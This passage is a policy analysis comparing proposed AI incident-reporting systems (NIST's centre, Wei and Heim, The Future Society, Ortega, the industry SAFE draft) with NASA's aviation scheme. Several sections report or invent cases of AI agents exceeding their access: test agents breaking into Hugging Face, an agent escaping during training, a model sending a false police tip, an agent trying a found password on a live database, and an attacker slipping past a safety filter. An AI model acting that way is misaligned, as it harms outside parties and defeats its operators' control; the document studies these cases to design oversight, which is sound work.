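NIST's AI centre has become much more involved with AI developers since 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes early agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. In June 2025, the Commerce Secretary turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The same document announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

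Some of this supports the choice of NIST. Companies that voluntarily hand over an unreleased model without its safeguards evidently trust the centre with sensitive information, and they might well tell it about a dangerous capability. In a letter to the White House, Senator Budd called NIST's experts a trusted resource for the country's leading AI developers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Testing also gives the centre no power to punish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally obliged to listen to it.

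However, the centre shares its work with people outside NIST. Experts from other parts of government may take part in its evaluations, and it runs a taskforce on national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency among the agencies that supply members. Involving these agencies makes sense for testing whether a model could help build a weapon, but an engineer who wanted only a few analysts to know her name would need a firm barrier between those analysts and the other agencies' staff.

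NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, has also used its own powers against a developer. In June 2026 it barred Anthropic from offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's strongest models, to foreign users, as Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* recounts. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Even so, if a company reported a dangerous capability to NIST, another part of the same department could restrict its sales because of it. ASRS reports, by contrast, go to NASA, which is outside the FAA's parent department, the Department of Transportation.

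The White House has meanwhile taken closer control of the centre. In April 2026 it removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) still placed it at NIST.

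Two former officials said the White House arrangement was informal, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Caroline Siegel Singh, an AI programme manager at the Federation of American Scientists, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

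Political control would worry reporters even if nobody altered a finding. An engineer might doubt that officials would follow up her report if her company had friends in the White House, or worry about how they would use it if her company was out of favour. The halt in publication also matters, because Croxton and colleagues had promised the public at least some of the hub's data, and much of ASRS's contribution to safety comes from publishing what pilots write.

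NIST could still host the hub. Croxton and colleagues proposed NIST as a whole, so the hub could sit with the vulnerability database, away from the model testers. That separation would be weaker than it seems, because the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director in November 2026. A legal ban on giving reporters' names to anyone outside the hub, including the rest of the Commerce Department, would do more to recreate NASA's position.

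NIST's own work on AI incidents has so far focused on how to respond to them, not on collecting reports. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented plans in *AI Incident Management* for two sets of guidance, one on responding to attacks against AI systems and the other on responding to harm from misuse or malfunction. These would help an organisation that already knows something has gone wrong, but they would not give an engineer anywhere to report it. The centre would also struggle to pay for a hub, because its entire annual allocation is $10 million, the low end of Croxton and colleagues' estimate for the hub alone.

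## RAND and The Future Society: where mandatory reporting ends and voluntary reporting begins

CSET wanted to require companies to report near misses, while all reporting to the Federation of American Scientists' hub would be voluntary. Work from 2025 fell somewhere between these positions. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied how nine older industries combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, a project they began at the Centre for the Governance of AI and finished at RAND, an American policy research institute. In December 2025 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, called for a national database. Companies would have to report deaths and other serious events to it, but reporting near misses would be voluntary.

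*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, sets out the choices that any designer has to make and advises on when each option makes sense, but does not propose a system of its own. Of the 30 papers on AI incident reporting that Wei and Heim reviewed, only three covered every choice on their list. Twenty-one did not discuss who would know the reporter's identity, 18 whether reporting would be mandatory, and 14 what the recipient would do with a report. Their searches ended in January 2024, so the count leaves out the think-tank designs published later that year.

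### Nine industries and seven choices

Wei and Heim started with 22 safety-critical industries listed in 11 earlier articles. They kept those whose reporting systems were public, well documented, open to at least two kinds of reporter and not mainly meant for emergencies. Cars, shipping and finance did not meet these criteria. Using laws, official guidance and academic descriptions, they classified 28 reporting systems from nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams and railways. Workplace safety and healthcare also met the criteria but have too many separate schemes to classify this way, so Wei and Heim used them only in the discussion.

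This method shows well what options exist, but it provides weaker evidence of what works. The study included only industries with established reporting systems, so it would miss any that had tried reporting and given up. Wei and Heim also chose the 28 systems deliberately, so the number that are mandatory is weak evidence of how common mandatory reporting is across industry. Several industries may share a practice because it works, or because legislators copied it from one another. The study does not weigh the drawbacks of reporting against the benefits, and Wei and Heim accept that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

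The table lists the seven choices, with the position of ASRS on each.

| Choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from events; holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, the public or governments; to a company, a private database or a public body | People who work in aviation, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Mainly safety |
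| Stage | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Anything short of an accident |
| Enforcement | Mandatory, voluntary | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential until NASA removes the details |
| What happens next | Sharing with trusted parties, publication, investigation, regulatory action | Alerts to whoever can fix the problem; a public database |

The list has no separate entry for legal protection, although Reynard thought ASRS could not survive without its ban on using reports as evidence. Wei and Heim discuss legal protection elsewhere in the paper.

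### From hazard to harm

The "stage" row divides events more finely than most AI proposals do. If a model can produce convincing fake videos of politicians, that ability is a hazard even while the model is unreleased and unused. Once the developer releases the model, the hazard becomes what Wei and Heim call a "situation", because people can now use it to do harm. A fake video of a candidate is a near miss if a social network removes it before it spreads, and a harm event if voters see it and believe it.

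Wei and Heim call the first two stages "issues" and the last two "incidents". The distinction affects who can report, because testers can find a dangerous ability before release, while the public is unlikely to notice anything until an event occurs. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that expert testers may need a different channel from the public.

Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that generally ends without harm because of something outside the system's control. For instance, the social network, not the model, stopped the fake video. On that reading, a dangerous answer blocked by a chatbot's own filter would not be a near miss, so officials would avoid the thousands of reports a day that CSET's definition might produce. But Wei and Heim warn that their definitions are not ready to be used in a rule, and a company could still argue about where its "system" ends.

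### One agency to punish and another to listen

A reporting system can help people learn from failures or help a regulator hold somebody accountable. In the literature that Wei and Heim reviewed, few systems do both, because the two goals tend to need opposite rules. Regulators usually oversee mandatory reporting, while bodies with no power to punish tend to run the schemes meant for learning.

Aviation pursues both goals by giving them to different agencies. Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for a voluntary scheme run by a non-regulator, and they credit its success partly to the FAA involving the industry early in the design. They also give a reason for using NASA that is unrelated to pilots' fear of punishment: a regulator may not want to collect reports that make its own work look bad, which is less of a concern for NASA.

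They suggest that AI may likewise need two systems, one for voluntary reports along the lines Shrishak proposed and another for public complaints, which could lead regulators to audit a company. Their findings on older industries support this separation, but they doubt that ASRS would transfer well to AI. A version for American railways attracted few companies. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their products can fail in almost any industry. The FAA also runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which barely exist in AI.

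Aviation also shows the value of having several reporting channels. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent that others had filed. After an AI failure, the model's developer, the firm that built a product on the model, and the user might similarly each hold part of the evidence.

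Users may not think to report AI problems to the government. In a European poll, 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent to the manufacturer and only 10 per cent to a public agency. A government channel for citizens would therefore miss many complaints unless companies passed them on. A single address for every kind of report would also help. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency. An AI equivalent could have received complaints about Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot that no regulator clearly covered.

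### What to make compulsory

Mandatory reporting in these industries generally covers serious harm, such as hospital deaths and certain airline accidents. Wei and Heim advise using voluntary reporting for events the mandatory rules don't cover, because serious harm is rare and people can learn a great deal from lesser events. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Wei and Heim do not rule out mandatory near-miss reports, which CSET wanted, but they found a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

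The paper's best evidence that a mandate can reduce harm is a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average when firms had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. Wei and Heim think the requirement may have deterred firms from careless practices. Because attorneys general can sue, the finding supports mandatory reporting as a means of accountability, but it offers little evidence about whether companies would candidly explain to a regulator what went wrong.

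Kesari's study also shows how much the wording matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies relied on the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. Carmakers similarly exploited vague wording when NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, asked for documents about defects. They denied that the defects existed or affected safety, and one manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problems NHTSA had identified.

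These cases support setting a precise threshold for mandatory reports, but they don't show where a legislator should set it for AI. Wei and Heim say it is unclear whether a law should list types of event, specify outcomes such as injury, or refer to how the system behaved. For the most serious incidents, they suggest that the company send a short notice soon after discovery, which it could amend as its investigation progressed. Officials could then respond quickly without expecting the developer to explain a complex failure immediately.

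Wei and Heim's advice on identity depends on who is reporting. Companies that report under a mandate usually do so openly or confidentially, so that investigators can follow up with them. Employees who may have contributed to a failure need more protection. Anonymity suits bystanders and others not responsible for the event, although it makes their reports harder to verify. However, Wei and Heim put anonymous and de-identified reports in one category, which obscures how ASRS works. An AI scheme that took only anonymous reports could not call reporters back, as NASA does.

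Fear of legal liability is among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents. Doctors might not act as they said they would, but the result fits aviation's experience. Wei and Heim recommend that policymakers decide in advance what liability a report creates and whether a court can obtain it. They also cite research suggesting that firms worried about lawsuits deliberately keep fewer records. If so, a badly designed reporting requirement could leave investigators with less evidence than before.

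### The Future Society's dividing line

Caroline Jeanmarie, The Future Society's director of US AI governance, outlined the group's proposed database to Basu in December 2025. Reporting would be mandatory for "high-consequence" events, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It would be voluntary for near misses and operational failures. Jeanmarie said the government usually learns about AI failures from the media, unlike in aviation or medicine. With a central database, companies that saw several similar incidents could look for the root cause.

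The Future Society had also worked on AI incidents internationally. Its *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a roundtable of more than 140 participants in London that month, which built partly on a workshop on AI incidents with OECD experts. The American plan is much less detailed. Basu's account of it names no operator for the database and includes no deadline, penalty for failing to report, or protection for employees.

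The dividing line is close to the general pattern that Wei and Heim found, and to aviation's split between the NTSB and NASA. But The Future Society would apparently put both kinds of report in one database. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated government body, from information sharing, a continuing exchange for collective learning. A company might be willing to tell other developers about a near miss but much less willing to report it to a government database that also records deaths.

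The line between mandatory and voluntary reporting is less clear for weapons threats than for deaths, because a threat may come to nothing. If a developer blocks a user who is asking how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the incident could be a weapons-related threat, which the company must report, or a near miss, which it may keep to itself. It makes sense to require reports before an attack happens, but the law would have to say which category takes priority. Discrimination is a separate gap. The Arkansas home-care algorithm would presumably count as an operational failure, which its vendor would not have had to report.

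Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, told Basu that a duty to disclose incidents would encourage everyone in the supply chain to solve problems earlier. He compared it with cybersecurity, where consumers may not hear about a breach until somebody tells them their information is on the dark web. That comparison supports making reports public, because a database that only companies and officials could read would leave those consumers no better informed.

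### Would a report help a company in court?

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, told Basu that sweeping requirements would burden developers and collect information of little use. He preferred a focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. His position may be close to Jeanmarie's, since her mandatory list is already fairly short. But he warned that reporting could expose companies to litigation, and that such a policy would then be unlikely to succeed.

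Jeanmarie replied that a properly designed system reduces that risk. She said that companies in litigation must show they acted reasonably, and that a company that had joined industry-wide monitoring, learned from reported incidents and made improvements would have documents to prove it.

Whether Jeanmarie is right depends on what the company did after it reported. The maker of a medical chatbot might report in March that the chatbot sometimes recommends double doses. If the company fixes the fault within a week and a patient later sues over a different error, Jeanmarie's reply holds, because the report is evidence that the company was careful. Thierer's warning applies if the company leaves the chatbot running and a patient takes a double dose in June, because the report then helps the patient prove that the company knew of the danger. A company still looking for the cause in June might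 have acted reasonably, but its lawyers would have to persuade a jury. Jeanmarie's reply is also weaker against product-liability claims that do not depend on whether the company took reasonable care.

Nothing in Basu's account of the plan would stop a patient's lawyer from demanding the report during discovery. Congress could prevent this by copying the 2022 law on cyberattacks, which keeps companies' reports out of court. But then the company couldn't show its report to a jury either, and would have to prove its diligence with other evidence, such as records of when it corrected the software.

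Jeanmarie's argument therefore works best if courts can see the reports, but the obvious answer to Thierer's objection is to hide them from courts. Hiding them seems more likely to produce candid accounts, as long as the underlying facts remain available. The patient could still demand the chatbot's logs and test results, and the company would have less reason to fear describing its own mistake honestly.

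### California's experts: a duty for developers, a choice for users

A group of experts who advised California on frontier AI policy in 2025 recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, in which a government agency would collect information about harms after a model's release. Developers would have to report the events on a list, while reporting would be voluntary for users. If a chatbot recommended a fatal dose, the developer might have a legal duty to report it, and the patient's daughter could send in her own account for the agency to compare with the developer's.

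The experts wanted to start with a short list of tightly defined harms, because long lists had led to other agencies receiving too many useless reports. Some of these experts had also written the National AI Advisory Committee's 2023 recommendation, which CSET criticised for being too narrow. Their California proposal partly addresses that criticism, since the agency would review the reports regularly and add to the list if harms were missing. The agency would pass reports to whichever regulators had authority over the problem, and might share anonymised findings with other developers.

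The experts did not expect a mandate to solve everything. They thought reporting would work best for risks that companies and regulators both wanted to reduce, or where reporters had a safe harbour from penalties. Some evidence suggests that compliance is low even where the law requires reports of vaccine reactions. The federal government's mandatory cyber-incident scheme may cost billions of dollars over ten years, far more than Croxton and colleagues allowed for a voluntary AI hub.

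They suggest that a developer might be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary of the results. This could undermine the scheme, because the events most worth reporting are often those that the tests failed to predict, and the exemption would apply to the developers best able to explain them.

The experts also wrongly credit the NTSB, an investigation board, with running incident-reporting systems that offer limited immunity. NASA and the FAA run those systems. A legislator who relied on this footnote could set up an investigation board and expect it to attract the kind of reports that NASA receives. California passed a law with its own reporting duty later that year.

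### Ortega: an agency that can order changes

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed an agency that, unlike NASA, could require companies to fix the problems they reported. The proposal covers only extreme threats, such as biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems.

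Before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model did not pose such a threat, with test results to support each claim. Any event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident. Suppose the company had claimed that its model could not help an amateur attack critical infrastructure. If it then discovered that the model was helping someone plan an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to tell the agency within 24 hours, even if the attack never took place.

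Ortega works through a hypothetical case in which an attacker gets a model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The company discovers what is happening and telephones the agency six hours later. Officials warn the grid and pass the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days after the first report, investigators obtain the attacker's exchanges with the model and find the trick that got past its safety filter. The agency then orders developers, including the company's competitors, to test future models against similar tricks before release.

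The national security case gives staff a clearer test than the OECD's question of whether an event "could plausibly lead to" harm. It also gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, because a case with few claims is hard to weaken. Ortega recognised this and suggested that the agency review each case before release to make sure it covered the main threats. It is still undecided how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as weakened.

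Like CSET, Ortega would require companies to report some near misses. Nuclear power shows that the law can successfully demand reports before any harm occurs. In 2024 an American nuclear operator had to report that a secondary containment structure had been inoperable for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. But nuclear engineers can list the safety equipment that has to work, and the regulator keeps inspectors at every plant. AI has no comparable list, so Ortega would have each company write its own.

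Ortega borrowed the NTSB's investigations and the FAA's rulemaking power from aviation, and nothing from ASRS. Ortega would give both jobs to one agency, which should shorten the time between finding a fault and correcting it. But engineers would have to explain their mistakes to the agency that could impose new requirements on their employer, and the proposal offers them no immunity or confidential channel.

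The duty to report would also begin only when a company released a model publicly, though Ortega noted that companies could in principle write similar cases for models they used internally. OpenAI's models were in a test environment when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so the proposal as written would not have required OpenAI to report the attack. That September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported a related gap in the White House's framework for advanced AI, which had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents their models cause before release.

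## The SAFE draft of 2026: an industry exchange that cites NASA's system

In August 2026, a group of technology companies proposed reporting rules for themselves, whereas Ortega wanted a government agency to decide which AI failures companies must report. The group belonged to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia had launched a week earlier, and called its plan the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would confidentially report security failures involving AI agents to the exchange, which would look for recurring causes and recommend ways to prevent such failures.

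The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced the draft on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) and invited public comments. The alliance had formed days after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face then helped write the draft, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat.

The announcement cites ASRS as an example of how safety-critical industries learn, but wrongly describes it as a way to analyse and respond to flight accidents, which ASRS excludes. The draft's confidentiality resembles that of NASA's system, but much of the rest is closer to accident investigation.

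### What members would report

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would agree to report any incident in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Companies would also report "certain near misses". The third item on the list may itself be a near miss, because the agent might never get in. This item gives companies a good reason to stop an agent as soon as they become suspicious, since they would then have nothing to report under it. However, a company that barely monitors its agents may never become suspicious.

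*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who expected near misses to be the most valuable reports. He said that breaches make headlines but nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails. He also thought the existing system for disclosing software flaws did not suit agents, because there is often no patch to issue when an agent misbehaves. How much SAFE's members learn from near misses will depend on how they interpret "certain".

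Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a member would have to report an attack even if it had believed the target was a simulation. Anthropic had described a similar case four days before the draft appeared. Three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Intent matters in ASRS because the FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, but SAFE has no penalties to waive and so can ignore intent.

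The list covers little besides security. If software gives Black rental applicants unfairly low scores, its maker would have no incident to report, because the software hasn't broken into a system or leaked data. Even some misbehaviour by agents might not count. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. It is hard to call this unauthorised access, because anyone may send the police a tip.

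### Logs in place of a pilot's story

After an incident, members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, a trace of its steps, its calls to other software, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), an article in a company newsletter, counts nine categories of evidence in the draft, including records of when a human approved an action. These records are much closer to what Ezell and colleagues said an investigator would need than anything in a news archive or on CSET's form.

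Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's reporting system, in which investigators can use data from an aircraft's flight recorder. Flight recorders are used in crash investigations, not in ASRS, but the comparison is still useful for AI. Boitano likened the flight recorder to the "harness", the software around a model that lets it use tools and can therefore record everything the model does.

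Some companies already keep such records. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a system at Uber that reconstructs what an agent did, from the first prompt to the outcome, and handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. CSET's proposed flight recorder, only an idea to explore in 2024, now looks practical for agents.

Logs can't fully replace a person's account. In Anthropic's case, a log could record each step of the attacks, but probably not why somebody had set up the test with an internet connection. An engineer could explain that the instructions were confusing or that the team was in a hurry. SAFE's reviews would cover "human operations" as well as the technology, so its analysts could ask her. But she would answer through her employer, and the company's lawyers might edit her account before the analysts saw it.

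### Deadlines

Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give the following timetable between them.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell any organisation the incident affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
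| 90 days | Give an update on fixing the problem |

Pilots who report to NASA within ten days may qualify for a waiver, but reporting later breaks no rule. The SAFE draft would require members to report within four business days and would give them no benefit for meeting the deadline.

The effect of these deadlines depends on whether they run from the event or from its discovery. Anthropic noticed the false tip only in late September, about two months after its model had sent it, and told the Philadelphia police in early October. If the deadlines ran from the event, a SAFE member with the same record would have missed the deadline for the first report by months. If they ran from discovery, the member might have been on time, but companies that seldom checked their logs would have the latest deadlines. The FAA avoids this problem by counting from the day the pilot became aware, or should have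 become aware, of the violation.

The public report at 30 days has no equivalent in ASRS, which never publishes an account under a company's name. It looks more like the NTSB's preliminary reports, except that the company would write it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft makes publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company that expected a lawsuit could reasonably claim a legal constraint, so reports on the most serious incidents might be the shortest.

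### What joining would mean

No law would require a company to join SAFE, but members would have to report. The draft falls between the Federation of American Scientists' hub, where every report would be voluntary, and CSET's legal mandate. Compulsory reports may be superficial, as Reynard warned. SAFE's evidence rules could partly make up for this, because a log is just as detailed when a company is reluctant to report.

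SiliconANGLE put the alliance's membership at more than 120 organisations in early August, including BlackRock, Intel and Visa. Joining does not mean they have agreed to report their failures. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites newcomers to contribute tools, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers, but does not list incident reporting among members' activities.

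OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance. According to The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had stayed out because he worried that people could turn open-weight models, which anyone may download, into weapons. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all models. He objected to the alliance's support for open models, so Anthropic might still have taken part in a separate exchange.

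Without these companies, SAFE could miss much of the evidence about an incident. If an OpenAI agent broke into a member's servers, the member could share its records of the intrusion, but only OpenAI would have the agent's prompts and the trace of its steps.

The draft invites developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers to take part. Most reporters would be organisations. An independent researcher might be able to report her findings, but an engineer at a member company would depend on her employer to file a report.

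### An operator built around its members

The Linux Foundation promised independent governance, in which no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. Nvidia reduced its own influence on 2 September by handing the alliance over to the foundation, but the exchange would still be made up of the companies that report to it. TinyFish objects that reports would go to the alliance itself, with no independent third party.

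Many alliance members sell AI products or security software, and the alliance's home page calls open models "foundational to secure AI". The draft's procedures would apply equally to open and closed models. But if SAFE had to decide whether an incident happened partly because an attacker could download a model and remove its safeguards, a company that sells closed models might doubt that the alliance would be willing to conclude that it did. SAFE could reduce that doubt by copying NASA's rule against analysts holding continuing jobs in the industry.

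Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". As with ASRS, regulators would not run the system. But the phrase leaves unclear whether observers could read the reports, and a company would want to know that before reporting a possible breach of the law.

### No penalty to waive

Like Shrishak's private database, SAFE could not waive a regulator's fine. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". Axios also found no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details.

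TinyFish argues, correctly, that an opponent's lawyer can demand the evidence a company preserves for SAFE. But a company that expects a lawsuit normally has to keep its records even if it doesn't belong to an exchange. SAFE would add to the risk mainly where a company would otherwise have deleted its logs before it expected a lawsuit.

The written report is a bigger problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. American courts usually let a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, but it can lose this privilege by showing those communications to outsiders. A cautious lawyer would therefore send SAFE the bare facts and withhold the analysis of what went wrong. The 2022 law on cyberattacks keeps some reports to the government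 out of court, but it doesn't protect reports to a private exchange.

The drafters are relying on security teams' habit of telling one another about threats, instead of offering immunity. Julien Soriano, a deputy security chief at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" to the proposal. But a company that shares threat intelligence is usually describing what an attacker did to it. The drafters want companies to admit when their own agents have attacked somebody else, which could do those companies far more harm. The two developers whose disclosures had prompted the discussion were also outside the alliance, so the limited opposition among members is weak evidence that companies with such incidents would disclose them.

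Legislators could supply the safe harbour that SAFE lacks. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that they pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. The brief concerns reports to public authorities, but a law could extend the same protection to reports that companies send to an approved private body.

### A pilot's objections

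Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, had used ASRS himself. He once flew into the corner of busy controlled airspace, thinking he had clearance, because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay clear. He wrote in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that he reported the mistake because NASA, as a public institution with no power to punish him, was a credible place to tell the truth.

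He found no such institution in the SAFE draft. He argued that the exchange would be governing AI, whatever its members called it, because it would decide what counts as an incident and which lessons to draw. He compared it to the management of internet addresses, which the United States began handing to a private-sector body in 1998. He thought that arrangement did not gain the international legitimacy it needed until 2016. He wanted SAFE to include people from more countries before its pilot phase, because the categories and working habits would be hard to change afterwards.

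Accascina's remedy is more modest than his criticism. He suggested that bodies such as the OECD and the UN's scientific panel on AI help design the categories and tests, and spread the lessons. They would have no veto and would not see confidential reports, so companies would still send their reports to an industry exchange. The NIST hub that Croxton and colleagues proposed would come closer to giving a public body NASA's role, though only in the United States.

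His other objection was that the draft says only that SAFE could publish material where appropriate. This material might include tests that other companies could run on their own systems, rules for detecting an attack and recommended settings. It could be more immediately useful than a CALLBACK article, since an engineer could run a test the same day. Accascina proposed keeping reports confidential and making lessons public by default. Any exception would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors but not decide alone whether publication was safe.

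His rule seems right for most lessons. Anyone can build an agent from a downloaded model, and those who never join the alliance are likely to make the same mistakes as its members. An attack method that still works is a reasonable exception, and a time limit would keep the exception from becoming permanent.

In a comment beneath the article, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, asked what SAFE could offer in place of immunity, which he thought lawmakers would be reluctant to give AI companies. He added that air traffic controllers can see a pilot's error without a report, whereas the public had known nothing of the recent AI incidents until the developers disclosed them. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the victim of an intrusion can sometimes detect it, as Hugging Face did, but the contrast holds for near misses inside a company. Accascina replied that Flores had made a "very good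 point" and that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record where none existed. None of the drafters joined the exchange.

### After the draft

The alliance's website still listed SAFE as a current request for comments in September 2026. No revised draft, adopted version or first report appears to have followed by early December.

The federal government also opened a reporting channel in October, when NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The practices include a way to share incidents and near misses with the three agencies. According to Hoefer, the agencies' definition of a "control incident" includes cases where an agent significantly breaks its operator's restrictions without instruction, even if nobody outside the company is affected. SAFE's list is mostly about other people's systems and data,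 so a developer that caught such an agent inside its own network might have more to report to the government than to the exchange.

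## One near miss under each design

In this invented example, a software company is testing an AI agent that repairs faults in its billing program. The agent is supposed to work only with a copy of the program and made-up customer records. On Monday night it finds a password in an old file and tries to use it to log in to the company's live customer database. The access control blocks the login, and the agent goes back to its task. On Thursday an engineer notices the attempt while reading the test logs. She tells her manager, who replies that the control worked, nobody was harmed, and nobody outside the company needs to know.

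Real developers have had similar surprises. According to a reader's comment on CircleID, a cloud firewall caught an Alibaba agent that had escaped during training. The team first assumed it was an ordinary security incident, and traced it to their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records. They reported it as an anecdote in a much longer research paper, and the press did not cover it for months.

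### A literal copy of ASRS

Suppose a public body with no power to punish AI companies ran an exact copy of ASRS. The engineer could file a report from home that evening without asking her manager. She would describe the password, the attempted login and how she noticed it. An analyst might call her to ask why a test machine could reach the live database. The staff would de-identify her report and destroy the original. If a widely used testing tool had left the password in the file, they could alert the tool's maker. Engineers elsewhere could read the de-identified account and check their own test machines.

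She would have no deadline for filing her report, because she has broken no rule and needs no waiver. A regulator could not use the report against the company.

The copy would still protect her less than ASRS protects a pilot. Any of thousands of pilots might have written an anonymous account of an altitude slip, but this manager knows of only one person who noticed the login, so he would recognise her from almost any description of it. If he fired her, or the company sued her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, the copy would not protect her, because the promises in ASRS bind only the regulator.

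### The same event under five AI designs

| Question | CSET | Centre for Long-Term Resilience (2024) | NIST hub | The Future Society | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the event count? | Probably, as a near miss | Not stated | Yes, as a hazard | Yes, as a near miss | Perhaps, as one of "certain near misses" |
| Must anyone report it? | The company, if it counts | Not stated | No | No | The company, if it is a member and the event counts |
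| May the engineer report alone? | Unclear | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Who receives the report? | An independent outside body | DSIT | Probably NIST | Not stated | The exchange |
| By when? | "Promptly" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Four business days |
| With what data? | A nine-part form and technical documents | Not stated | As much as the reporter chooses | Not stated | Prompts, steps, credentials and other records |
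| With what protection? | None proposed | Not stated | Name known only to staff; a ban on retaliation over credible threats | Not stated | A confidential first report, but no immunity |
| What does the public learn? | Perhaps a summary | Perhaps something, if the system is the government's | Some of the data | Not stated | Lessons or a company report, where appropriate |

For the Centre, "not stated" means that the executive summary of its 2024 paper does not cover the point. For The Future Society, it means that Jeanmarie's outline in Basu's article does not cover it. The answers for SAFE are based on published accounts of the draft.

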